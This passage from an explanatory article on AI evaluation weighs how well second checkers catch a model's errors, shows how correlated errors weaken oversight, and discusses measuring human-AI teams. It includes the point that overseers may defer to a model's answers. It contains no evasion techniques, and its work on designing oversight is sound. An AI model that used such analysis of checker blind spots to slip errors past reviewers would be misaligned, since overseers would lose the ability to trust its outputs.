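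Overseers may do worse in practice than these figures suggest, because the people in those studies answered without seeing the model's answer. An overseer usually sees it and may be inclined to accept it, just as one translation reviewer accepted most of the planted false errors.

### Choosing a second checker

The most accurate checker isn't always the best one to add. The table compares three checkers for the same model. The correlation of 0.8 for a similar model is close to the highest kappa that Geirhos and colleagues found between two image networks in 2020. The correlation may be higher or lower for today's language models.

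| Second checker | Own error rate | Correlation with the model's errors | Errors that slip past both | Disagreements to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar model | 10% | 0.8 | 82 | 36 |
| A skilled reviewer | 20% | 0.4 | 68 | 164 |
| A weaker but independent reviewer | 30% | 0 | 30 | 340 |

The independent reviewer makes three times as many mistakes as the similar model, but lets through less than half as many of the first model's errors. It also disagrees with the first model much more often, mostly on questions that the first model got right. Someone has to settle each disagreement, and the figures in the table apply to the case where they always do so correctly. An independent reviewer is a good choice where a missed error would do serious harm, as in a check for dangerous code, but a similar model may be good enough where errors do little harm.

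Researchers who compare people's mistakes with a model's try to remove the effect of items that everybody finds hard. Someone choosing a checker should keep that effect in, because an error goes uncaught whether the checker and the model share a bias or the question is just difficult. The cause matters only when choosing a remedy. A different kind of checker may help with a shared bias, such as the preference for texts credited to a human author, while a hard question may need more time or a specialist.

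The calculation is too pessimistic for tasks with more than two possible answers, because two checkers can be wrong in different ways. People and models often gave different wrong answers to the same ARC puzzle, and such a disagreement would still alert someone to a problem.

Evaluators can also measure a checker's value directly by mixing known model errors with correct answers and counting how many errors the checker catches. With 100 errors, a catch rate of 32% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Errors should be about as common in the mixture as in real work, since people may be more alert if half of what they see is wrong.

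### Measuring the team

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to evaluations that pit models against people. They want researchers to measure how well people and AI do together, because people mostly work with AI. They also argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so tests in which a model competes with people encourage developers to build AI that replaces workers. Such tests give a model no credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a person learn.

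Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which making a model more accurate could make a human-AI team less effective, because people found the model's behaviour harder to predict. In a study by Woelfle and colleagues, human-AI teams appraising medical evidence were 89% to 96% accurate, higher than people or AI alone. But a review by Schmutz and colleagues found that adding an AI teammate often harms coordination, communication and trust.

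Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping tests of models on their own as a cheap first screen, followed by tests with simulated users, and then trials with real people for systems close to release. They accept that simulated users probably lack human fatigue and many human biases. The visual-question study, in which models failed to imitate people who had only glimpsed a picture, supports this caution.

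The case for measuring human-AI teams is convincing where people will work with the system. But a team's score is hard to interpret without separate scores for the person and the model. If a team gets 91% of questions right, the person alone gets 80% and the model alone gets 90%, nearly all of the team's advantage over the person could come from accepting every answer the model gives.

The overlap between their errors determines how much better the team could have done. With independent errors, at least one of them is right on 98% of the questions, so a team that always knew whom to believe would score 98%. At a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 93.2%. A score of 91% is therefore close to the best possible in the second case and far from it in the first. (A team could exceed the limit only by finding an answer that neither would have found alone.)

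OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, shows why all three scores are useful. Physicians wrote some answers from scratch and others by improving on a model's answers. They improved the answers of models from September 2024, but not those of models from April 2025. The joint scores alone would have shown that the answers got better, but not that the physicians had stopped contributing to their quality. The test may have undervalued the physicians, because a model did the scoring and doctors seldom write long chat messages.

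In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those working with Opus, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that Fable 5 was more helpful on that task. But this ratio doesn't show how much either model adds to a person working alone, or whether Fable 5 would have done as well without the person.

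Kulveit and colleagues propose a trial that would answer those questions. It would compare four ways of fixing real software problems: programmers alone, AI alone, programmers and AI working side by side, and programmers and AI taking turns. They want the field to stop relying on the comparison between the first two. They also point out that people differ in how well they work with AI, so researchers need to measure each person's skill at this too. Otherwise, a team with an experienced user could make a weaker model look better than a stronger one.
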